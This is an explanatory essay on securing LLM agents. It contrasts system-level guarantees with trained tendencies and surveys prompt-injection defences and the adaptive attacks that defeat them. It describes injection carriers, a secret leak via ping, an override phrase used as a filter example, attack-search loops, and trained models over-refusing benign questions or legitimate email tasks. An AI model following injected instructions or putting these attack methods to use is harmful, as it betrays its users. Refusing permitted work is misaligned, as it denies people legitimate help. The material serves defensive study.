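# Model-level tendencies and system-level guarantees in the security of probabilistic AI components

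## What counts as a security guarantee, and what counts as a tendency

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text, trained on very large collections of writing. Companies now build LLMs into products that handle email, source code and business records, and some of the text that reaches those products comes from people who want to misuse them. An LLM in such a product is a probabilistic component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour comes from data and which has no specification of what it should output for every possible input.

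Engineers can protect a product that contains a probabilistic AI component in two broad ways. They can change the model itself, chiefly by further training, so that it resists attacks more often. This model-level defence produces a tendency, which testers can measure. Engineers can also design the surrounding software so that the model's outputs cannot cause certain kinds of harm. This system-level defence can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs, provided its assumptions hold. Security reviewers, who decide whether a product's security claims are good enough for an organisation to use it, need to know whether they are looking at a tendency or a guarantee.

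### One stream of text, and software that acts on it

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step it takes the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. That sequence contains all the information the model has about the current job: the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier steps. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label stretches of text as coming from the system, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. The tags imply a ranking. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions.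 But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model has only its training to determine how much weight to give them.

An AI agent is a model together with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, which is text that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary code outside the model reads that text, runs the function and appends the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. A system-level defence is possible because the model can only request an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and other software controls what happens to the request.

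An agent that helps maintain a software project might have tools to read the project's public bug reports, read and write files in its code repository, and post public comments. Anyone on the internet can file a bug report.

### Prompt injection, and why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the model reads so that the model will follow them. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the product directly. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes the usual sequence, in which a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software joins the page's text to the user's request, and the model receives both as a single input. The attacker's instructions may be hidden on the page as white text on a white background, but they can work just as well in a plain text file. For the maintenance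 agent, they would arrive in a bug report. A model can follow an attacker's instructions without doing damage, and Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

To a web developer, this looks like an old problem with a known fix. Many programs query their databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds the query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. For example, it might look up bugs with `WHERE author = '` followed by the visitor's text and a closing quotation mark. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns them all. The fix is the parameterised query. The developer defines the SQL first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name separately. The database then treats the visitor's entire text as an author's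 name and finds no match. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference for web developers, states that a database queried this way will always distinguish code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied".

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so developers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token. The post concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

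Experiments mostly support him. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of them. Ye and colleagues studied newer models. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a classifier to read, from the model's internal state, which role the model assigned to each token. Then they put an entire short conversation about gardening inside user tags. The classifier still scored the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85 per cent for reasoning, on average, and 2 per cent for user text. The reasoning score had also been 85 per cent with the correct tags. These figures come from one conversation and one model, but tests on further models showed a similar pattern.

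*ASIDE* (2025) describes a partial exception. It changes the model's architecture by rotating the vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word has a different internal representation as data than as an instruction. Models built this way scored better on separating the two, even without dedicated safety training. A model can therefore represent the difference between instructions and data, but how it uses that difference is still learned behaviour, so a better separation score measures a tendency and does not establish a guarantee.

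### The confused deputy

David C offers another comparison, to a flaw that security engineers have known about for decades. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

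Each half of the program was correct on its own, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege can induce to misuse its authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file and would write debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user.

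The same pattern occurs with AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent took every action under a trusted identity.

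Hardy could fix his compiler because a programmer knew which line of code wrote which file, but a model has no such lines. When the maintenance agent emits a call to write a file, nothing in the call records whether the maintainer's words or a stranger's bug report caused it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. His argument applies only to the model, and the software around it can still refuse to run a call.

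### The two claims, stated exactly

Let P be some property that matters, for instance "the agent writes no file outside the documentation folder". A guarantee has this form:

> For every input x that an attacker in the threat model can supply, P holds, given assumptions A.

The threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and control, and what they want. If the attacker is a stranger who can only file bug reports, x ranges over every possible bug report, including ones nobody has imagined. The assumptions A might be that the file tool checks paths correctly and that the agent has no other way to write files.

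A tendency has a different form:

> On inputs drawn from distribution D, P holds with frequency f.

Here D describes where the test inputs came from. If a team writes 1,000 hostile bug reports and P holds for 990 of them, the measured f is 0.99. This tells us about bug reports like those in the test. An attacker, however, chooses x rather than drawing it from D, and can keep trying new inputs until one works. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a checking component that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent.

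A guarantee is not automatically a better claim than a tendency, because it covers only P and is only as good as A. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out. In one case study that Christodorescu and colleagues collect, the assumption behind that rule failed because the developers had let `ping`, a network test command, run without approval. A planted instruction made the agent leak secrets through the address lookup that `ping` performs. For some properties, such as "the agent's comments describe the bug accurately," no one knows how to provide a guarantee, and a good tendency is the most anyone can offer.

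### Why randomness is the wrong test

Practitioners often use other terms for this distinction. Microsoft, for example, divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic defence can make an attack less likely but, "due to randomness in the system", may not prevent or detect every instance. A deterministic defence uses design choices to guarantee that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains probabilistic parts such as LLMs. The definition of a deterministic defence fits the guarantee described above well, but the definition of a probabilistic defence is a problem because it attributes the weakness to randomness.

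Developers can set a model to choose the most probable token every time, which in theory makes it repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models still vary in practice. A perfectly repeatable model would always give the same answer to the same bug report, but testing it on that report would establish nothing about a report that differs by one word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several US universities and other companies, likewise observes that deterministic inference can still produce prohibited actions when an adversary changes the input. If anything, repeatability helps the attacker, since an input that works once will work again.

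A keyword filter that blocks any text containing "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic, and it guarantees that this phrase never reaches the model. The guarantee has little value because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase the attack.

A security guarantee can be probabilistic, as it often is in cryptography. A message authentication code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that proves a message is genuine. A forger who guesses a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 1 in 2^128. This bound covers every attacker and every message they might try, provided the key stays secret and certain mathematical problems are hard. The randomness comes from the defender's key, which the attacker can neither see nor influence, whereas a tendency is a frequency over inputs, which the attacker controls.

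A guarantee therefore differs from a tendency in that it covers all inputs. Microsoft's classification of defences fits this distinction better than its definition does. It lists its injection detector, Prompt Shields, as a probabilistic defence. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attack techniques, and it could miss a new technique without any randomness being involved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) keeps the same two labels but justifies the ranking better, on the grounds that probabilistic defences are heuristic and so cannot provide deterministic guarantees.

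### The trusted computing base

Every security guarantee depends on some components working correctly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", the combination of hardware, firmware and software responsible for enforcing a security policy. The policy still holds however a component outside the TCB misbehaves, but a fault inside the TCB can void the guarantee.

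*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB contains the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy (the explicit rules for allowing or refusing an action) and the reference monitor, which checks every security-relevant action and cannot be bypassed. The paper treats the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. It makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour and allows for a hidden backdoor in the model's parameters, so the security argument should still hold if the model is replaced.

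Suppose the maintenance agent's developers add a second LLM that reads each proposed file write and answers "allow" or "refuse". Enforcement of the policy now depends on learned behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a probabilistic NX bit. The NX bit is a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never executes what is stored there, and defences against whole families of attack rely on that guarantee. Even if the second LLM never erred, its behaviour could not be proved correct because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, no formal specification states which actions it should allow after which histories. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

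Designers still put probabilistic models in the trusted computing base (TCB), sometimes openly. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has two LLM-based classifiers in its TCB, and their decisions affect what content reaches the agent and which actions it may take. The paper treats reducing reliance on these classifiers as a priority and raises the question of whether deterministic checks could replace one of them entirely.

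Authors also draw the TCB's boundary in different places. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt in the TCB but treats the model's outputs as untrusted code that other software must validate. The survey counts a component as part of the TCB if compromising it would undermine security, as tampering with the weights would. A more useful test for any single claim is whether P would still hold if the model output the worst text an attacker could choose. The answer depends on P, so the same model can be outside the TCB for "no writes outside the documentation folder" and inside it for "no misleading public comments".

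### What a security reviewer does

A reviewer first works out whether each claim about a product is a guarantee or a tendency. If the developers of the maintenance agent claim that it cannot write outside one folder, the reviewer reads the code that checks paths and looks for other ways the agent could write to the disk. If they claim that the agent resists prompt injection, there is no such code to read, so the reviewer has to ask which attacks the developers tried and who wrote them.

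In interim advice of 20 August 2026, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In its May 2026 guidance, it advised organisations to settle before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

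Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after all the controls are in place, and someone with the authority to accept it has to do so. David C wants those risk owners to know that no product or appliance will eliminate the risk of prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the residual risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

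## What fine-tuning for security changes in a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from what the trainers want, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model has the same structure but slightly different weights.

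Security fine-tuning trains a model on examples that contain simulated attacks. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions from untrusted sources in situations like those in the examples, but it does not add a rule against following them to the model's weights.

### Privilege levels and reserved delimiters

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, where code may do anything. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposed the same for models. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. The original method had three levels. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the trainers invented conflicts between the levels,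 then used supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach GPT-3.5 the right responses. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI deployed this method in GPT-4o mini. The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels and weights severe violations more heavily in the loss.

According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), model providers now deliberately train models to give more weight to text with a privileged label, such as a system message. Ordinary training data encourages the same tendency, because assistants in recorded conversations almost always follow the system prompt. An attacker who can pass off a tool's output as a system message therefore benefits from the training.

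*StruQ* (2024) dealt with forged labels partly in ordinary code. Its front end puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate fields, marked off by reserved delimiters. A filter deletes those delimiters from the data, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes. If the filter works, it guarantees that untrusted data, such as a stranger's bug report, cannot contain a genuine delimiter, but it does not guarantee what the model does with the text between delimiters. An imitation, such as a row of hash signs followed by the word "instruction", can still fool the model.

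The rest of StruQ is training, which starts with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. It uses examples in which the data field may contain an extra instruction, but the target response is always the answer to the developer's prompt. The loss is −log p(y | x), where x is the whole input, y is the target response and p is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks, reaching about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

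### One preference pair, worked through

StruQ's loss includes only the right response. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Unlike a classifier with two outputs, a language model has countless possible responses, so the attacker's preferred response may remain likely even as the right one becomes more likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same input, with the safe response preferred over the one that follows the injected instruction.

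*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), the successor to SecAlign, gives an example. The trainers take an ordinary exercise from a public dataset, with the instruction "Given a dish name, provide a recipe" and the data "Omelette". To make the input x, they keep the instruction and add a question from another exercise to the data, which becomes "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?"

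The model generates both responses before any security training. Its answer to the clean exercise, an omelette recipe, becomes the safe response, y_safe. Its answer to the yoga question alone becomes the injected response, y_inj. Nobody has to label anything by hand, and the injection does not have to be harmful, since the training only teaches the model not to follow instructions in the data field.

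Both versions of SecAlign use a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

```
loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_safe | x) / π_ref(y_safe | x) ]
             − β · log[ π(y_inj | x)  / π_ref(y_inj | x)  ] )
```

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become, and its logarithm is positive for a rise and negative for a fall. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The trainers choose the constant β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original because a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss.

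At the start, the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and that some training has made the recipe 4 times as likely as before and the yoga answer 1,000 times less likely. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (1.39 + 6.91) = 0.83. Since σ(0.83) is about 0.70, the loss has fallen to 0.36.

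The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If the recipe became half as likely as before and the yoga answer 10,000 times less likely, the loss would be slightly lower still, even though the model had become worse at producing the recipe. The formula also has no term for any third response, such as saying nothing.

### Why the result is a tendency

The optimiser works on the average of this loss over all N training examples:

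```
average loss = (loss on example 1 + ... + loss on example N) / N
```

A guarantee has to cover every input an attacker can supply. A hostile bug report filed next year is not among the N training examples, so the model's response to it does not affect the average loss. Training changes that response only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for every input. Two sets of weights can have the same average loss but respond to the report differently, and minimising the loss does not favour the safer set.

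Fine-tuning does not guarantee a model's behaviour even on the training examples. The average loss can be low while the loss on a few examples is high, and the yoga answer in the example above became less likely but not impossible. A worst-case loss over all inputs could provide the right kind of guarantee, but nobody can compute it for every text an attacker might write. Researchers can certify a model's behaviour only for narrow, precisely defined sets of changes to an input.

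The indirect effect can still be large. SecAlign's training examples contained only two simple kinds of attack. In 90 per cent of them, the extra instruction simply appeared in the data, and in the other 10 per cent it followed a fake answer to the original request. The training still carried over to attacks the model had never seen. When Chen and colleagues tested it against optimised attacks, in which a program searches for wording that works, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) mostly stayed below 10 per cent. One such attack had succeeded against StruQ more than 50 per cent of the time.

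### What the model learns in place of the intended rule

If two rules agree on every training example, the loss is the same for both, and the model may learn the easier one. In SecAlign's training examples, the injected instruction always comes at the end of the data. Both "ignore instructions in the data field" and "ignore the last instruction in the input" fit those examples.

In the *Meta-SecAlign* experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with injections only at the end of the input learned to ignore the last instruction it received. Chen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attack text arrives through tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment. The model returned an empty message because the user's request was the last instruction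 it had received. It completed 59.8 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without any defence and 15.5 per cent after this training. Its attack success rate fell from 14.7 per cent to zero, but this is weaker evidence of security because the model so often did nothing.

To remedy this, the researchers put about half the injections at the beginning of the data. Task completion rose to 84.5 per cent, with an attack success rate of 1.9 per cent. The change removed one shortcut they had noticed, but others may remain.

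Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts systematically. They applied StruQ and the original SecAlign to Llama 3 and Mistral models and tested them on harmless inputs, changing one surface feature at a time. To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt and scored each answer separately. The results for MMLU, a set of questions covering 57 subjects, were:

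| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

Neither question contained an attack. When a prompt had five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral answered them less and less often as the prompt went on. Li and colleagues' explanation is that training can reach a low loss by using a surface feature, such as position, and ignoring the text's intent if the feature better predicts which training text is an attack. They simplify SecAlign by modeling the training as a choice between the labels "benign" and "attack", but their explanation matches what *Meta-SecAlign*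 found independently.

The study's evidence on trigger words is weaker than its abstract suggests. The researchers tested the models on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. The undefended Llama model refused 7.1 per cent of them, the StruQ version 12.4 per cent and the SecAlign version 15.9 per cent. For Mistral, StruQ raised refusals from 2.7 to 15.0 per cent and SecAlign lowered them to zero. The abstract's figure of up to 50 per cent comes from separate filter models that screen text before it reaches the main model. One of these, LakeraGuard, refused 9.1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5 per cent of those with trigger words. It still refused 47.7 per cent after the researchers removed the words, so the words explain only part of the difference. The researchers also claim that the defences do worse on unfamiliar topics, but their evidence is accuracy scores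 from an experiment that did not separate familiar from unfamiliar topics.

Sometimes the rule that fine-tuning is meant to teach causes the failure. *ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for an outreach message based on a résumé, but Meta-SecAlign replies that it sees no tasks in the email. The model has learned to ignore instructions in external data, even though this user wanted it to follow them.

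### When the weights change again

Any measurement of a trained defence applies only to the weights that were tested. Those weights change when providers update their models or customers fine-tune them for their own work. If the new training examples include no security pairs, nothing in the new loss keeps the weights where the security training left them.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list "fine-tuning that removes safeguards" among the known vulnerabilities of the training stage. They cite work on this from 2022 and 2023 and add no measurements, so the survey does not show how quickly resistance to prompt injection fades, or whether it always does.

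*Meta-SecAlign* offers indirect evidence that the resistance is sensitive to training details that seem unrelated to security. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the simulated attacks the same but took the safe and injected responses from GPT-5 instead of from the model itself. The attack success rate on SEP, a benchmark of injections in ordinary text tasks, was 36.2 per cent, against 4.0 per cent with the model's own responses. The experiment compared two ways of doing the security training, not the effects of later changes, but it gives a customer reason to distrust an old test result after an update. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests, which repeat the same security tests after each change to the model.

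### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that this kind of training can never produce a guarantee, however good it becomes. They assume that the model processes instructions and untrusted text in a shared space, so a given word starts as the same vector whoever wrote it. They also assume that the model has no tamper-proof mark that records each token's source and keeps the two kinds of text apart, and that its security decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, come from the same shared computation.

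A model has semantic-faithful control if replacing the untrusted text that follows its trusted instructions with another text of the same meaning never changes its security decisions. The two texts differ only in something like character encoding or a meaningless string at the end.

The argument starts with a detector that classifies text as trusted or untrusted from the model's internal vectors. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions of vectors. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The distributions of initial vectors must overlap somewhat because instructions and data share common words. Pant and colleagues assume that there is also some overlap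 in the deeper layers, where the vectors reflect context.

The next step in the argument is that untrusted text must enter the computation behind the model's decisions, since a model that could not read the data would be useless. Finally, an attacker can re-encode a text in endlessly many ways. Training covers only a finite number of them, and correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This last step resembles the point about the average loss, applied to different encodings of one message.

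According to the theorem, no mechanism operating inside the shared computation can guarantee the property. The proof supports that conclusion, but it also includes the claim that the property fails for an encoding outside the training set. That does not follow, because a model may behave correctly on an input that nobody checked. A model that refused every tool call and every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the property completely.

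Semantic-faithful control would not stop prompt injection on its own, either. It lets decisions depend on the meaning of untrusted text, so a model that obeyed an attacker's request no matter how it was encoded would meet the definition.

The argument therefore rules out a perfect guarantee from training, but not useful robustness. Pant and colleagues accept this, writing that layered defences remain valuable and that "what is ruled out is provable completeness within the current architecture". Their experiment is consistent with this. They tried five injection techniques on a Llama and a Mistral model, and both models refused all the harmful requests. The length and wording of the replies changed, which the researchers take as a sign of the attacker's influence, though they concede that it does not violate their property in the strict sense.

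The impossibility theorem does not apply to models that process instructions and data in separate encoders, or to systems in which software outside the model authorises tool calls. Pant and colleagues also exempt *ASIDE*, the design that rotates the vectors of data tokens. Being exempt from the theorem does not by itself guarantee that a design is secure.

### The case for training

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defence trained into a model could protect every agent built on that model without special effort from the agents' developers. System-level defences require developers to redesign their software, and the existing ones suit only a limited range of tasks. Meta-SecAlign adds no computation when the model runs. It was trained on general instruction-following exercises, yet its resistance to prompt injection carried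 over to calling tools and browsing the web. The main obstacle is that the training requires access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work on fine-tuned defences, wrote in 2025 that no major provider yet offered a secure model.

Training also addresses harms that are hard to express as a rule about actions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV contains an instruction to describe them as the best fit for the position. If the attack works, the model writes a dishonest summary without calling a forbidden tool or opening a forbidden file. Software outside the model can limit where the summary goes, but no one has a rule that separates an honest assessment from a planted one. The maintenance agent's public comments on bug reports raise the same difficulty.

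The methods are still improving. ReasAlign trains the model to reason before it answers. Li and colleagues took questions and passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and inserted both harmful and harmless instructions into the passages, so that the model would not learn to equate injections with harmful content. GPT-4o mini then wrote reasoning that identified the injected instruction and returned to the user's question. At run time, a separately trained judge model scores several candidate reasoning steps and picks the best.

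Many tests in the CyberSecEval2 benchmark contain legitimate instructions inside the external data, like Alice's email. ReasAlign completed 94.6 per cent of the users' tasks on this benchmark, compared with 56.4 per cent for Meta-SecAlign and 78.2 per cent for the undefended model. The reasoning accounts for much of the security gain. A version trained on the same data but without reasoning had an attack success rate of 66.9 per cent on SEP, compared with 1.1 per cent with reasoning. All these tests used fixed attacks. The extra reasoning usually increases the computation needed for each answer.

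Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own mistakes in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*. They insert attacks into records of agents using tools and sample the model's next action several times. Sometimes the model obeys the attacker. A stronger model then writes an explanation that identifies the attack and compares the sampled actions with the correct one. Fine-tuning teaches the original model to produce the explanation followed by the correct action. The loss is again an average over training examples, which are built from 402 user tasks and 38 injection tasks.

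On AgentDojo, this training cut the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.6 to 1.3 per cent, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 17.0 to 1.1 per cent. Against an attacker that had trained on the defended Llama model, the rate ended below 20 per cent, while Meta-SecAlign's exceeded 60 per cent. Without any attack, the training raised the Llama model's task completion rate from 27.8 to 37.1 per cent but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 60.8 to 51.6 per cent.

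The improvement also depends on how a customer runs the model. When the researchers switched off the reasoning step in the trained Qwen3-8B without changing its weights, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.1 to 14.3 per cent.

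## How measured resistance changes when attackers adapt

Only 1.9 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but that benchmark's attacks were older than the defence. A static evaluation like this one uses a fixed set of attacks written before anyone knew the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an adaptive attack on Meta-SecAlign, also on AgentDojo tasks, that succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

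### Why a fixed test set measures the wrong thing

For a defence d and an attack text x, let s(x, d) be the probability that the attack succeeds. A static evaluation with n attacks measures an average:

```
static rate = ( s(x1, d) + ... + s(xn, d) ) / n
```

The testers chose x1 to xn without reference to d. An attacker chooses x once d is in place, and looks for the highest success probability that their time and money can find:

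```
attacker's rate = max s(x, d), over every x the attacker can find
```

Suppose the developers of the maintenance agent test it with 100 hostile bug reports, and one of them works every time while the rest never do. The static attack success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who finds the report that works can file only that one and succeed every time.

The developers of a defence usually know the same public attacks as the testers and may have trained on them, which lowers the average attack success rate further. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Some developers, including SecAlign's, also run an optimisation attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* objects that these attacks are usually off-the-shelf algorithms, run with little compute and not adapted to the defence.

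A static score can also change a lot when only the style of the attack changes. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compared a stock attack, which openly orders the model to drop its instructions, with passages that a language model had written to blend into the surrounding document. In a financial report, such a passage might read like an analyst's comment. With no added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the stock attack in 90 trials but followed the disguised passages 14.4 per cent of the time. A team that tested only the stock attack would have concluded that Haiku needed no added defence.

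Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse, following the stock attack in 38.9 per cent of trials and the disguised one in 21.1 per cent. Pai describes this as stronger resistance to open commands, but a higher rate means weaker resistance. Spotlighting, a defence that marks off untrusted text and tells the model about the markers, cut Gemini's rate on the stock attack to 11.1 per cent but left its rate on the disguised attack almost unchanged, at 20.0 per cent. The samples are small, and a language model judged the outcomes. The attacks were not fully adaptive, since the model that wrote them was given the document but did not adjust its text to the defence.

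### Twelve defences in four families

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon.

Three of the twelve defences, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, add text to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. RPO, a jailbreak defence, uses an optimiser to find a passage that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Three others train the model itself. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign target prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks.

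Four more are separate filter models: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor's design is proprietary.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs from the first. MELON flags any tool call that appears in both runs, because the call probably came from instructions inside those outputs.

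### How the attackers searched

Every attack in the study repeats the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The study ran this loop in four ways.

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which change of token would help most. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them only against RPO.
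- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates. It gets five rounds per session to improve a text, with the defended system's response and a score after each round. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and updated the attacking model's weights as it went.
- The search attack borrows from evolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising earlier texts, another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the process continues for up to 800 queries to the target.
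- People wrote attacks by hand in an online competition.

The paper sets out three levels of access: an attacker may see everything inside the model, its outputs and their probabilities, or only its outputs. Access varied by defence. Against the filters, for instance, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try. The researchers placed no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They justify this with a long-standing assumption in security that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources.

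### The results

Eight of the defences, including Meta-SecAlign, were tested against the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases from the messaging, travel and office tasks. Each cell below gives two success rates in per cent, first for AgentDojo's fixed attack and then for the adaptive search. The last column uses the Meta-SecAlign model as the base, so its first row shows that defence alone and the other rows show it combined with a second one.

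| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 0 → 64 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 84 |

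The paper's text gives static rates "as low as 1%" for the prompting defences. Spotlighting reached that figure in combination with Meta-SecAlign, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro it barely improved even the static rate.

Static attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 100 per cent of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Chen and colleagues made Meta-SecAlign. The security training therefore removed most of the static successes but almost none of the adaptive ones. It did raise the median number of queries a successful search needed, from 14 against plain Llama to 37 against Meta-SecAlign.

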